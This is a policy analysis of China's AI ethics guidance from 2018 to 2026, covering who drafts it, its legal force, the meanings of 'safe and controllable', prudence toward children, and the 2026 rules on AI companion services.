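# Safety and controllability principles for AI services in China's AI ethics guidance: prudence, precaution, tested performance and meaningful human control

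## The bodies that write China's AI ethics guidance

China's AI ethics guidance is a loose collection of principles, pledges, norms and technical guides that research institutes, industry alliances, learned societies and expert committees have issued since 2018. Much of it calls for AI to stay safe and under human control, and very little of it is law. The government prompted this work in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI development plan promising a first set of laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025 and a comprehensive system by 2030. Ministries, institutes and companies then began developing the ethical guidance. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 paper from MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, describes the result as a government-directed conversation among many parties.

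### Who the authors are

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) wrote one of the best-known texts, the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, and consulted universities and companies on the draft. BAAI is a research institute backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government, and its founding members include Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a research body directly under the State Council, contributes mostly through its people. Zeng Yi, a CAS researcher, led the writing of the "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles". He also linked CAS to two nominally separate bodies, as head of BAAI's centre for AI ethics and a member of the science ministry's expert committee when MERICS wrote.

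Company pledges come from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together universities and technology firms. It drafted a Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline in 2019 and followed it with the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories of the AIIA commitments. Companies from other countries had made similar promises, the Seoul Commitments, earlier that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments also approached Chinese firms but did not win broad support among them.

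AIIA has close ties to the state. A group of institutions led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planner, founded it in October 2017, according to CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president is also the alliance's secretary-general. A former vice-minister of industry chairs its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). (SESEC is a project through which European standards bodies and the European Commission follow Chinese standardisation.) At the next plenary, in April 2026, a serving ministry official gave a keynote and set out the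 ministry's five priorities for the AI industry, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026).

Most learned societies work under the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which has 210 national member societies. On 13 April 2026, sixteen of them, in fields from automation to computer science, issued a joint initiative on global AI governance. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) summarises the initiative, which makes security the baseline for research and well-being its guiding aim.

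The science ministry's expert committee, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, is closer to government. In 2021 it had seven members, including executives from the retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. It wrote the Governance Principles of June 2019 and the Ethical Norms of September 2021. In 2021 MERICS called the Governance Principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then.

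The last of these bodies is a standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts national standards and also publishes guidance in its own name. TC260 named 22 organisations as drafters of its January 2026 draft guide on the safe application of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Sixteen are state institutes, ministry data centres, state-backed laboratories or state-owned banks. The other six are technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group, and there are no consumer groups on the list.

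### How far "civil society" fits

Civil society usually means associations that people form outside the state and business, and that are free to oppose both. The term fits these bodies badly. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, avoids the term when discussing the three principal texts of 2019, and lists the bodies that wrote them among those that discuss AI ethics "in a formal, government-endorsed capacity". The science ministry backed two of the three texts, and the industry ministry backed the Joint Pledge.

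CAST is the most instructive case because it describes itself differently in English and Chinese. *About Us*, on its English website, calls it China's "largest non-governmental organization" of science and technology professionals and a bridge between them and the Party and government. Its Chinese budget for 2019, which CSET translated as *China Association for Science and Technology 2019 Budget* (2020), also describes it as a bridge, but calls it "a people's organization under the leadership of the CPC", the Communist Party. The budget's list of duties begins with contact with scientists and propagation of the Party line, but the ten tasks on the English page don't mention the Party line. CSET adds in its own note that the Party runs CAST. The two self-descriptions can both be true, since CAST is not a ministry, but the English one omits the Party's leadership.

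Some of these bodies are "public institutions" (事业单位), a category for which English has no word. According to the translator's notes to CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), a government department creates and leads a public institution to provide a service such as research or education. Public institutions are not government agencies, and their staff are not civil servants. CAICT is a public institution, and so is the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which published an AI white paper with ethical considerations as early as 2018.

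MERICS reserves the term "civil society" for citizens who challenge how AI is used, rather than the bodies that write ethics guidance. In 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over facial recognition at its gates and won. The same year, users of the face-swapping app ZAO protested over privacy, and regulators told its owner to correct the fault. These citizens got results without writing any ethics principles, though MERICS adds that China's political system limits how far such pressure can go.

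These documents are not simply government texts issued under other names. MERICS warns against treating all Chinese academic work on AI ethics as an instrument of the state, and finds sincere concern among the scholars. Companies involved in the drafting also have their own interests. The state's influence shows more in what is left out of the debate, which stays within the party-state's goals. Several firms with ethics commitments have also sold facial recognition to the police. "State-affiliated" is therefore the safer description of all these bodies, though the learned societies have the loosest ties to the state and the ministry's committee has the closest.

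### The ladder of force

What a document can demand depends on its legal form more than on its author. The forms make a rough ladder of seven rungs.

Voluntary principles and pledges rank lowest. They bind only those who adopt or sign them, and only morally, so a company that breaks them risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. In July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version of the AIIA commitments, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), and CAICT said it would work with signatories through disclosure and testing. AIIA members may also face softer pressure to stay in favour, since CSET found that the state has at times used AIIA to choose which companies receive subsidies.

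The expert committee addressed its 2021 Ethical Norms to every person and organisation that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the official notice of their release, describes the norms as offering "ethical guidance" (伦理指引). They carry the ministry's standing, but according to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the text contains no enforcement method and no punishments.

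The next level is technical guidance, which consists of TC260's frameworks and practice guides. TC260's secretariat classes the practice guides as "standards-related technical documents", not as standards. The newest general text of this kind, the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0 (TC260-005), came out on 19 May 2026. Tsinghua University, CESI, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, according to Jiang and Shi's *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (2026). The public had little time to comment, as the notice was dated 17 April and set a deadline of 26 April (Lexis China, *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, 2026). According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), the guideline creates no new rules and restates existing law and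 common industry practice for firms, regulators and testing bodies. Ignoring it therefore carries no separate penalty, though a company that does so may still break one of the laws it restates.

Mandatory national standards in China have the prefix GB, short for *guobiao* (national standard), and recommended ones have the prefix GB/T. Under Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), in SESEC's English translation, firms must implement mandatory standards, while the state encourages them to adopt recommended ones.

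Companies don't have to follow recommended (GB/T) standards, but Article 27 obliges them to disclose which standards they do follow, and their products must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. Under Article 36, a company whose products fall short of the standards it has declared faces civil liability. A firm that announces that its chatbot follows GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard on the security of generative AI services, is therefore bound by it, while a competitor that makes no such announcement is not, at least under this law. Regulators can also give a recommended standard more force by using it in launch tests. Alliances and societies may write "group standards" as well, which their members apply by agreement and others can adopt voluntarily.

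Mandatory GB standards, by contrast, are binding. Article 10 reserves them for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, national security and the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails to meet them. A breach can lead to civil liability, administrative penalties, an entry in the company's credit record, public notice and, in serious cases, prosecution. One such standard is GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content. Under TC260's January 2026 guide, companies are to "meet" (满足) this standard but "refer to" (参考) GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard.

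Departmental measures are rules that ministries and bodies of similar rank issue within their powers, and they bind everyone in their scope. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in this form in 2023. A provider that violates the Interim Measures is penalised under the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Government departments used the same form in 2026 for the ethics review of AI.

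Only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws in the strict sense, which both courts and regulators apply. NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* records that the Standing Committee passed the current Standardization Law by 148 votes to 1. Ranking standards below ministry measures is a simplification, because a mandatory standard takes its force from this law and can be as binding as a ministry's measure.

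### Developers, providers and users

TC260 defines a generative AI service as one that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public. A model that runs on a company's own servers and is open only to its staff does not count. More loosely, an AI service is any AI system that one party offers to others for use.

TC260-005 divides the people involved into three groups, which SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) sets out in English. Developers build and revise the application, service providers offer it to others, and users use it in their work or daily lives. If a software company builds a program that reads lung scans, a hospital group offers it to its clinics, and a radiologist consults it, the software company is the developer, the hospital group is the provider,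 and the radiologist is the user. The patient fits none of the three roles. If the software company also sold access to clinics directly, it would be both developer and provider. A start-up that offers its own chatbot using another firm's model is a provider, even though it trained nothing.

TC260 assigns duties by role. It expects developers to keep their work traceable, providers to let people opt out and to have a way to intervene in an emergency, and users to use AI sensibly and lawfully.

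Other documents divide the roles differently. TC260's January 2026 draft lists four: the supplier of data, the party that builds and deploys the system, the party that operates it (usually the one users deal with) and the user. "Service provider" is closest to the operator. The 2021 Ethical Norms instead classify activities as management, research and development, supply, or use. Management includes making policy and standards and supervising others, so the norms address regulators too. TC260-005 mentions the authorities only as readers who may find the text useful.

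### The main documents, 2018 to October 2026

TC260 has added to the list since publishing its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024. The latest entry is a guide for individual users, which USITO, the American technology industry's office in Beijing, noted in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

| Date | Document | Author | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI Standardization White Paper | CESI | Voluntary principle |
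| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI | Voluntary principle |
| May 2019 | Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline (draft) | AIIA | Voluntary pledge |
| June 2019 | Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI | Science ministry's expert committee | Expert norm |
| 2021 | Practice guide on preventing AI ethics and safety risks | TC260 | Technical guidance |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Science ministry's expert committee | Expert norm |
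| 2023 | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration and six other departments | Departmental measure |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Technical guidance |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | AIIA | Voluntary pledge |
| 2025 | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content | National standards authorities | Mandatory standard |
| 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025, security of generative AI services | National standards authorities | Recommended standard |
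| July 2025 | AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | CAICT and partners | Voluntary pledge |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Technical guidance |
| 2026 | AI ethics review measures | Central government departments | Departmental measure |
| April 2026 | Initiative on AI governance | 16 CAST societies | Voluntary principle |
| May 2026 | Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 (TC260-005) | TC260 | Technical guidance |
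| August 2026 | Practice guide for individual users of AI services | TC260 | Technical guidance |

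## What "safe and controllable" means

"Safe and controllable" (安全可控) is the standard Chinese phrase for AI that causes no undue harm and stays under control. AIIA and the science ministry's expert committee both used it as the heading of a principle in 2019, and other bodies have expressed much the same idea in other words. They mostly leave it undefined, so readers have to infer the meaning from the clauses by asking what should be controlled, by whom and how.

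### What eight texts want controlled

A group of industry experts and academics launched the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development in September 2018. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reports that they wanted risk assessment and security oversight of critical processes, such as machines improving or copying themselves. They also wanted laws and ethical norms to settle who is responsible in each kind of application. The article does not specify who would carry out the assessment and oversight, or how.

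A Shanghai expert committee issued another initiative under a very similar name in July 2019. It shares at least five themes with the 2018 text and also lists "transparent supervision". The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's notice, *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019), presents it as the new committee's first document and does not link it to the earlier one.

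In the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of May 2019, BAAI focused on the system itself. Under the heading "Control Risks", it asked researchers and developers to keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems in order to protect the data, the system and its surroundings. It specified no other means, so developers decide how much improvement is enough. BAAI also said users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended, and should have a way to withdraw their data and leave the service when something unexpected happens.

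AIIA was more specific a few days later. Under Article 5 of its draft Joint Pledge, in New America's *Translation* (2019), members would ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of losing control. They would also assess its risks and make it more robust and harder to tamper with. Of the four texts from 2018 and 2019, this is the only one known to include an act of control. But AIIA did not say which humans would do this, and "promptly" could mean within a second for a car and within a day for a credit-scoring model.

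The science ministry's expert committee released its Governance Principles on 17 June 2019. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), published by a Stanford University project on Chinese digital policy, AI systems are to "gradually achieve" auditability, supervisability, traceability and trustworthiness. The principles do not mention human takeover. Auditors work from records, usually after the event, so these requirements are closer to inspecting a system than to stopping it. The committee also wanted more capacity for assessing and managing AI security but did not name anyone to do this.

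AIIA asked for something different in its later *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seventeen companies promised to put a leader in charge of AI safety, set their own risk baselines, and have red teams (testers who attack a system to find its faults) try out each model before release or update. The company's own staff exercise control here, mostly before the public sees the model. The companies mentioned "uncontrollable elements" only once, as a research topic connected with AI agents and robots.

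CAICT and its partners removed even that mention in July 2025, when CAICT's framework replaced the passage with a promise to assess and prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. Loss of control is a different risk, because it can happen without anyone misusing AI. The framework adds commitments on frontier risks and international cooperation, but neither its Chinese nor its English text contains a promise that people will be able to stop or take over a model. The closest commitment is an emergency response plan for infrastructure incidents, which was already in the 2024 commitments.

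The learned societies returned to the larger worry in April 2026. In the English version of their initiative, they want AI to always remain "under human control". The Chinese version differs slightly, calling for technological development to stay within the range that humans can control (人类可控范围). This requirement concerns the direction of the whole field, and an engineer could not use it to decide whether a given product needs a switch. The societies list loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape as potential systemic risks. They propose measures that scholars can take, namely ethics review, joint safety research, and monitoring and early warning.

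TC260 returned to products in May 2026 and divided control among several parties. According to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), the phrase "Control Remains with Humans" explains one of nine principles, and human control also comes first among the minimum requirements. TC260 gives providers the duty to allow opting out and to prepare for emergencies, and it tells developers to exercise "extreme caution" and not to chase metrics alone. It also lists overreliance among the dangers of AI. Mok, in *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, highlights the related advice to avoid blind reliance and keep human judgment. Control in this sense is partly a habit of mind, because a clerk who approves whatever the system proposes does not control it, even with a working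 override.

### One word for safety and security

Translators disagree about the first half of the phrase because 安全 means both safety and security. English speakers call it a safety problem if a care robot drops a patient because of a software fault, and a security problem if a hacker makes it do so. 安全 can refer to both, and to state security.

English translations render 安全 as "safe", "secure" or both. New America and DigiChina print both words ("secure/safe" or "safe/secure"). The CAS Institute of Automation (2019) carries another English version of the Governance Principles, in which the same heading reads "Safety and Controllability". AIIA's 2024 "Safety Commitments" became "Security and Safety Commitments" in CAICT's 2025 English version, although the Chinese title still used only 安全. Lexis China called the draft of TC260-005 "Ethical Security Guidelines", while SESEC called the final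 text "Ethics-Safety Guidelines".

No single English word fits every clause. In Article 5 of the Joint Pledge, resistance to tampering is a matter of security, while human takeover also guards against malfunction. The English text of the Beijing AI Principles shows the distinction most clearly, using "security" for the data, "safety" for the outside environment and both words for the system itself. New America's translators remarked that phrases such as "secure/safe and controllable" position the Joint Pledge to fit broader trends in Chinese digital governance.

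The Chinese wording varied too. In the Chinese release of the Governance Principles, the introduction has "safe, controllable and reliable" (安全可控可靠), the preamble has "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全可靠可控), and the heading of the principle omits "reliable". The phrase was therefore probably not a defined term.

### Four senses of "controllable"

The second half of the phrase leaves open who holds the control. Take a bank whose AI agent answers customers and moves money between accounts. At least four things could make it controllable:

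- operator control: the bank's staff can halt a transfer or correct the agent
- user exit: a customer can refuse the agent and deal with a clerk
- state supervision: a regulator can inspect the records and order changes
- supply independence: the bank can keep the agent running if a foreign supplier of chips or software cuts it off.

An agent could meet any one of these and fail the other three. For instance, a bank that runs everything on Chinese hardware may still have no way to stop a transfer halfway.

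Operator control is the plainest sense, and both AIIA's "takeover" (2019) and TC260's "emergency intervention" (2026) refer to it. A stronger version appears in a guideline on robot research, which a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee issued on 30 November 2026. According to People's Daily, the guideline says humans must be able to intervene where necessary and keep final control over a robot's decisions and actions. The principle's heading joins "safe and controllable" to "human supervision" (安全可控、人类监督), perhaps because the drafters doubted that the first phrase alone covered supervision.

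Only two of the eight texts include user exit, meaning a way to leave a service. The Governance Principles contain a right to choose and a way to revoke consent, but both come under privacy, and the revocation covers only personal data. BAAI put user exit under informed consent, and TC260 put it among the provider's duties. Treating it as a kind of controllability therefore groups things the drafters kept separate, but the grouping is useful because a person on the receiving end of an AI service has few other means of control.

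State supervision is harder to define. When the expert committee wrote that AI should be auditable and supervisable, it allowed for private auditors as well as officials. The government was more direct in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. It called on countries to make AI more safe, reliable and controllable, and said that anyone who supplies AI to another country should accept the jurisdiction of that country's law. According to SESEC, TC260-005 ranks national interest and social order above individual well-being. If a customer leaves a service and wants her records erased, but an inspector wants them kept, this ranking seems to favour the inspector, though data protection law would decide a real case.

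None of the eight texts includes supply independence in its clauses on safety and control. It belongs to industrial policy, where "control" has a long history. In 2006 the State Council declared that in key areas "real core technologies cannot be bought". According to Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*, the State Council treated home-grown technology as a condition of sovereign control over economic development. The South China Morning Post reported that a Politburo meeting similarly stressed control over the advanced technologies that national development needs. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) connects "indigenous innovation", another slogan of this policy, with a long tradition of self-reliance.

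The two vocabularies meet in at least one technical document. TC260 added a clause to its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) that requires a supply chain security assessment of the hardware and software underlying a model. The clause does not ban foreign parts, so a company could in principle pass the assessment with imported chips. But it shows that a document about safe AI can address concerns about suppliers without changing its vocabulary.

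| Text | Operator control | User exit | State supervision | Supply independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Initiative, 2018 (He) | Oversight of self-improvement and self-replication, by nobody named | None reported | Possible under the same clause | None reported |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Developers improve controllability | Yes, in unexpected circumstances | None | None |
| Joint Pledge draft, 2019 (New America) | Human supervision and prompt takeover | None | None explicit | None |
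| Governance Principles, 2019 (DigiChina) | General call for controllability | Personal data only | Audit and supervision, by nobody named | None |
| AIIA commitments, 2024 | Company tests before release | None | None | None |
| CAICT framework, 2025 | Company tests before release | None | None | None |
| Societies' initiative, 2026 | Human control in general terms | None | None explicit | None |
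| TC260-005, 2026 (SESEC) | Emergency intervention | Yes, as a general right | Serves regulators as a reference | None in the official summary |

### Two chatbots

Suppose a telephone company makes a chatbot the only way to query a bill. The chatbot is nearly always right, but the customer can't switch it off or ask for a person. This service could pass under Article 5 of the Joint Pledge if the company's own staff can take over. An auditor with full records would find little to object to under the Governance Principles' clause on control. The Beijing AI Principles give no clear answer, because they provide for withdrawal when something unexpected happens, and this chatbot is working as its makers intended.

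Under TC260-005, the company is in the wrong because it has not guaranteed a right to opt out. That seems the better answer. A customer may want to speak to a person because her husband has died and the account is in his name, or because her complaint is about the chatbot, and a more accurate chatbot would not help her in either case.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose one time in five, but both the user and the provider can stop it instantly. The service is unsafe even though the provider has full control and the user can always exit. AIIA wanted systems to be reliable as well as controllable, and the expert committee also listed the two separately. The AIIA commitments name medicine among the fields where companies should give priority to testing for safety and reliability. The chatbot falls short of all these expectations, and a working stop button does not make up for that.

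The button does little because somebody has to notice the mistake before pressing it. Stopping works well when the fault is visible and the harm builds slowly, as when a delivery robot drifts off its path. But a wrong dose looks just like a right one, and the harm may follow as soon as the patient acts on it. TC260's advice to keep human judgment is more relevant, but it relies most heavily on patients, who usually know less than anyone else involved. One wrong answer in five might be tolerable in a program that suggests film titles, but the clauses don't specify an acceptable error rate for that or any other use.

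### Whether one text holds the whole set

None of the eight texts includes all five elements (prudence, precaution, accuracy testing, robustness and human control) in the provisions compared here.

AIIA's 2019 draft includes robustness, risk assessment and human takeover, but no rule about slower or more careful release and no test of accuracy. BAAI includes robustness and encourages research on the risks of superintelligence, which leans towards precaution. It asks for a "cautious attitude" only about applications that could have huge effects on jobs. The companies' commitments of 2024 and 2025 include testing before release, but they mention accuracy only for training data, and accurate training data does not guarantee correct answers. The learned societies want human control and monitoring of potential dangers, but they set no technical requirements. TC260-005 calls for extreme caution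 and human control, but its official summary does not mention robustness or accuracy tests.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) comes closer. Its first principle is to be "inclusive and prudent to ensure safety", and its fifth is to ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. The preface includes "safe and controllable" in its guiding approach and warns that AI's development may outpace human foresight and control. However, "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) is a maxim for regulators, who are meant to leave room for new industries while watching the risks, which is different from asking a company to hold back a product. The headings of the five principles don't mention accuracy, robustness or precaution.

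The full set of principles therefore comes from several documents. Prudence comes chiefly from TC260, and precaution from BAAI's long-term planning and the societies' list of potential risks. Testing comes from the companies' commitments, robustness from the 2019 texts, and human control from AIIA's draft and TC260-005. A company that signed the 2024 commitments promised in them to test its models, but not to let users leave. It also cannot breach "China's AI ethics principles" as such, because no single document contains them all.

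### The charge of vagueness

Critics can fairly object that the phrase is too vague to bind anyone, mainly because of the verbs used with it. A company can claim to "continuously improve" controllability after almost any change to its product, and a duty to "gradually achieve" auditability has no deadline. The drafters also tend not to say who must act, so if nobody takes over a system in time, no particular person has broken the pledge. Adding penalties to a text such as the 2021 Ethical Norms, which prefer the wording "controllable and trustworthy", would not fix this, because there would still be no clear test for when a penalty applies.

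Defenders can reply that the phrase was never meant to be sufficient by itself, and that its purpose is to set the subjects of later standards. There is good evidence that some drafters saw it that way. In Article 11 of the Joint Pledge, AIIA asked its members to make principles such as security and controllability more measurable, and to build the capacity to assess them. New America reported that the science ministry had set up its expert committee to research policy recommendations, so part of the committee's role was to supply ideas for others to turn into rules.

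Later events fit the reply. A draft plan for AI standards followed in August 2020, with security and ethics among its main parts, according to the summary in AGORA's *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020). In 2024 the industry ministry and other departments issued another guide, which CSET says governs how China writes standards for AI and its uses in industry. By 2026 the wording had gained more force. Ten government departments issued trial rules on ethics review that made "controllability and trustworthiness" one of three things reviewers should focus on, as People's Daily Online's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports. A reviewer may now ask a company how its system meets that description.

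The defenders have the stronger case, but only up to a point. The sequence does not prove that the early texts caused the later rules, since bodies close to the ministries contributed to both and may simply have kept using a familiar formula. The early texts also set only part of the later agenda. AIIA's duty of prompt takeover, the most concrete idea of 2019, was missing from the alliance's own commitments five years later, while TC260's requirements for generative AI included a supply chain assessment that none of the early clauses had called for. "Controllable" can mean four different things, so the people who draft a standard choose which of them a company must prove.

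## Prudence in releasing and using AI services

Prudence (审慎) means that the people who build, supply or use AI set stricter standards and release or adopt it more slowly when they don't yet understand its effects well. A developer may test a model for longer, a provider may open a service to adults first, and a school may wait a year before buying the service. Prudence covers everyday doubts about a product, while precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established its cause or likelihood.

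Chinese guidance often calls for care without giving a reason, as TC260 did when it told developers to use "extreme caution". A 2020 set of principles on children gives the clearest reasoning.

### Why products for children should meet higher standards

BAAI and fourteen other organisations, including Xiaomi and the tutoring company TAL, endorsed *Artificial Intelligence for Children* (2020), a voluntary text subtitled "Beijing Principles". Its "Control risks" clause calls for "strict and prudent principles" and gives an argument for them:

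- Researchers have yet to study how AI influences children's minds, bodies and behaviour.
- Children's own thinking and behaviour are highly uncertain.
- AI products for children should therefore meet higher standards of maturity, robustness, reliability, controllability, safety and security.

The drafters left out a step in the argument, which is that people who know little about a product's effects or its users should demand more of the product because it is what they can change. Most parents would probably accept that. The drafters also didn't specify how much higher the standards should be, or higher than what (presumably the standards for adult products).

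Children are unpredictable, which is a good reason to want robustness, meaning steady performance when inputs are odd. A child may type half a question, or ask a maths program whether her grandmother is going to die. But robustness does not make up for the lack of research. A tutor that never makes a mistake could still teach a child to stop trying, and only time and study would reveal this. Of the listed standards, maturity comes closest to addressing the problem, if it means a record of use long enough for slow effects to appear. Elsewhere, the principles call for long-term follow-up studies and warn against pursuing short-term benefits, so the drafters seem to have seen the problem.

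Researchers now know far more about how children use AI. Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed 8,563 pupils in seven provinces in 2025, as People's Daily (2026) reported in *AI成为未成年人“聊天搭子”，如何引导*. She found that 60.0% of primary pupils used AI, compared with 56.1% in junior high school. Homework help was the most common use the newspaper reported, at 71.0%, and 21.5% of children preferred chatting only with AI to chatting with real people. A single survey can't show whether AI made these children withdraw or withdrawn children turned to AI, so the drafters' point about missing research still largely holds.

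### Prudent companies and prudent regulators

"Inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎), the maxim about giving new industries room, uses the same Chinese word for prudence to describe the regulator's duty. If a company wants to sell a talking toy to five-year-olds and nobody has studied such toys, a prudent company may decide that it knows too little to sell the toy, while a prudent regulator may decide that it knows too little to ban it.

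Regulators can wait if companies are careful, but problems start when a company treats the regulator's patience as evidence that its toy is safe.

Regulators can show restraint by writing lighter rules. The departments behind the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI dropped the draft's fines from the final text and preferred to guide providers to correct faults first. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, took this as a sign that the legislators wanted to encourage innovation.

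But the maxim doesn't guarantee light rules, and quoting it does little to settle how strict a rule should be. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft of its measures on human-like interaction services, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*. Article 3 of the draft paired inclusive and prudent supervision with preventing "abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). The final Article 3 keeps the maxim but replaces the warning with encouragement for services to aim for the good. Yet the final measures include fines and ban some of the most intimate services for children, while also encouraging providers to expand into child care.

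### The 2026 rules on human-like interaction

Five departments led by the Cyberspace Administration issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. As a departmental measure, they bind every provider in their scope. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm City-Yuwa, translates them in full. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and that offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and learning tools are excluded if they involve no such interaction.

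Under Article 14, providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual relative, a virtual partner or a similar relationship. They need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also build a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and let guardians receive alerts, block characters and limit spending. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors, and asking for a date of birth is not enough. Once they identify a minor, they must switch the user to this mode or take other prescribed steps.

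**Dependence.** These duties protect adults too. Providers may not flatter users so heavily that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer (Article 8), and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service (Article 10). If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them prominently that a machine is writing the replies. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind any user, dependent or not, to watch the time (Article 18), although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the duties towards dependent users.

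Article 19 requires providers to give users an easy way to leave, by a button, a spoken request or a keyword. The provider must then stop promptly and may not keep the user talking. For example, a provider would be in breach if its virtual friend responded to "goodbye" with repeated messages about how lonely it will be.

Providers must also assess safety and report to the provincial regulator when they launch a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), for harm to someone's life or health. That is little for a large company, so the power to shut down a service probably matters more.

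Deciding when a user has become dependent is difficult. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that there is no measurable threshold for "inducing addiction" or for when a person must step in (Feng (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*). Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* adds that emotional dependence is not a separate item in the safety assessment and may show up only indirectly, such as in data on hours of use.

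The Measures are also imprecise about whom to protect. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the Measures use a single criterion for vulnerable groups, and propose taking users' mental condition into account. The Measures single out minors and elderly people, so a recently widowed man of forty gets only the general protections, though he may be more likely to become dependent on a service than a happy pensioner.

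### What providers changed

The largest providers withdrew custom-character and agent features. Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. Alibaba's Qwen switched off human-like agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July, when ByteDance's Doubao also switched off its agent functions. These features had let users build tutors as well as companions, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Doubao users had until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

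Smaller companion apps mostly added checks for minors. MoMood now asks under-18s for a guardian's details and limits them to English practice or emotional guidance. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four characters available, all teachers or homework helpers. Zhong (2026) reports in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* that some platforms lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Minors can still get past the checks. A month after the Measures took effect, *AI陪伴新规满月* (Beijing News, 2026) described a pupil in her final year of junior high who had four accounts on one companion app. Three were adult accounts, which had no time limit and mostly offered her romance plots. Yao Rong, an education scholar, told Zhong that pop-ups and a minor mode don't prove that a platform has done its duty, because the product's design may still make users dependent.

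The Measures also apply only within China. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, an app that the Shanghai company MiniMax offers abroad, after journalists found that its characters had sent children sexually inappropriate messages. Talkie let users report their own age without strong checks, according to *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (Singh, 2026).

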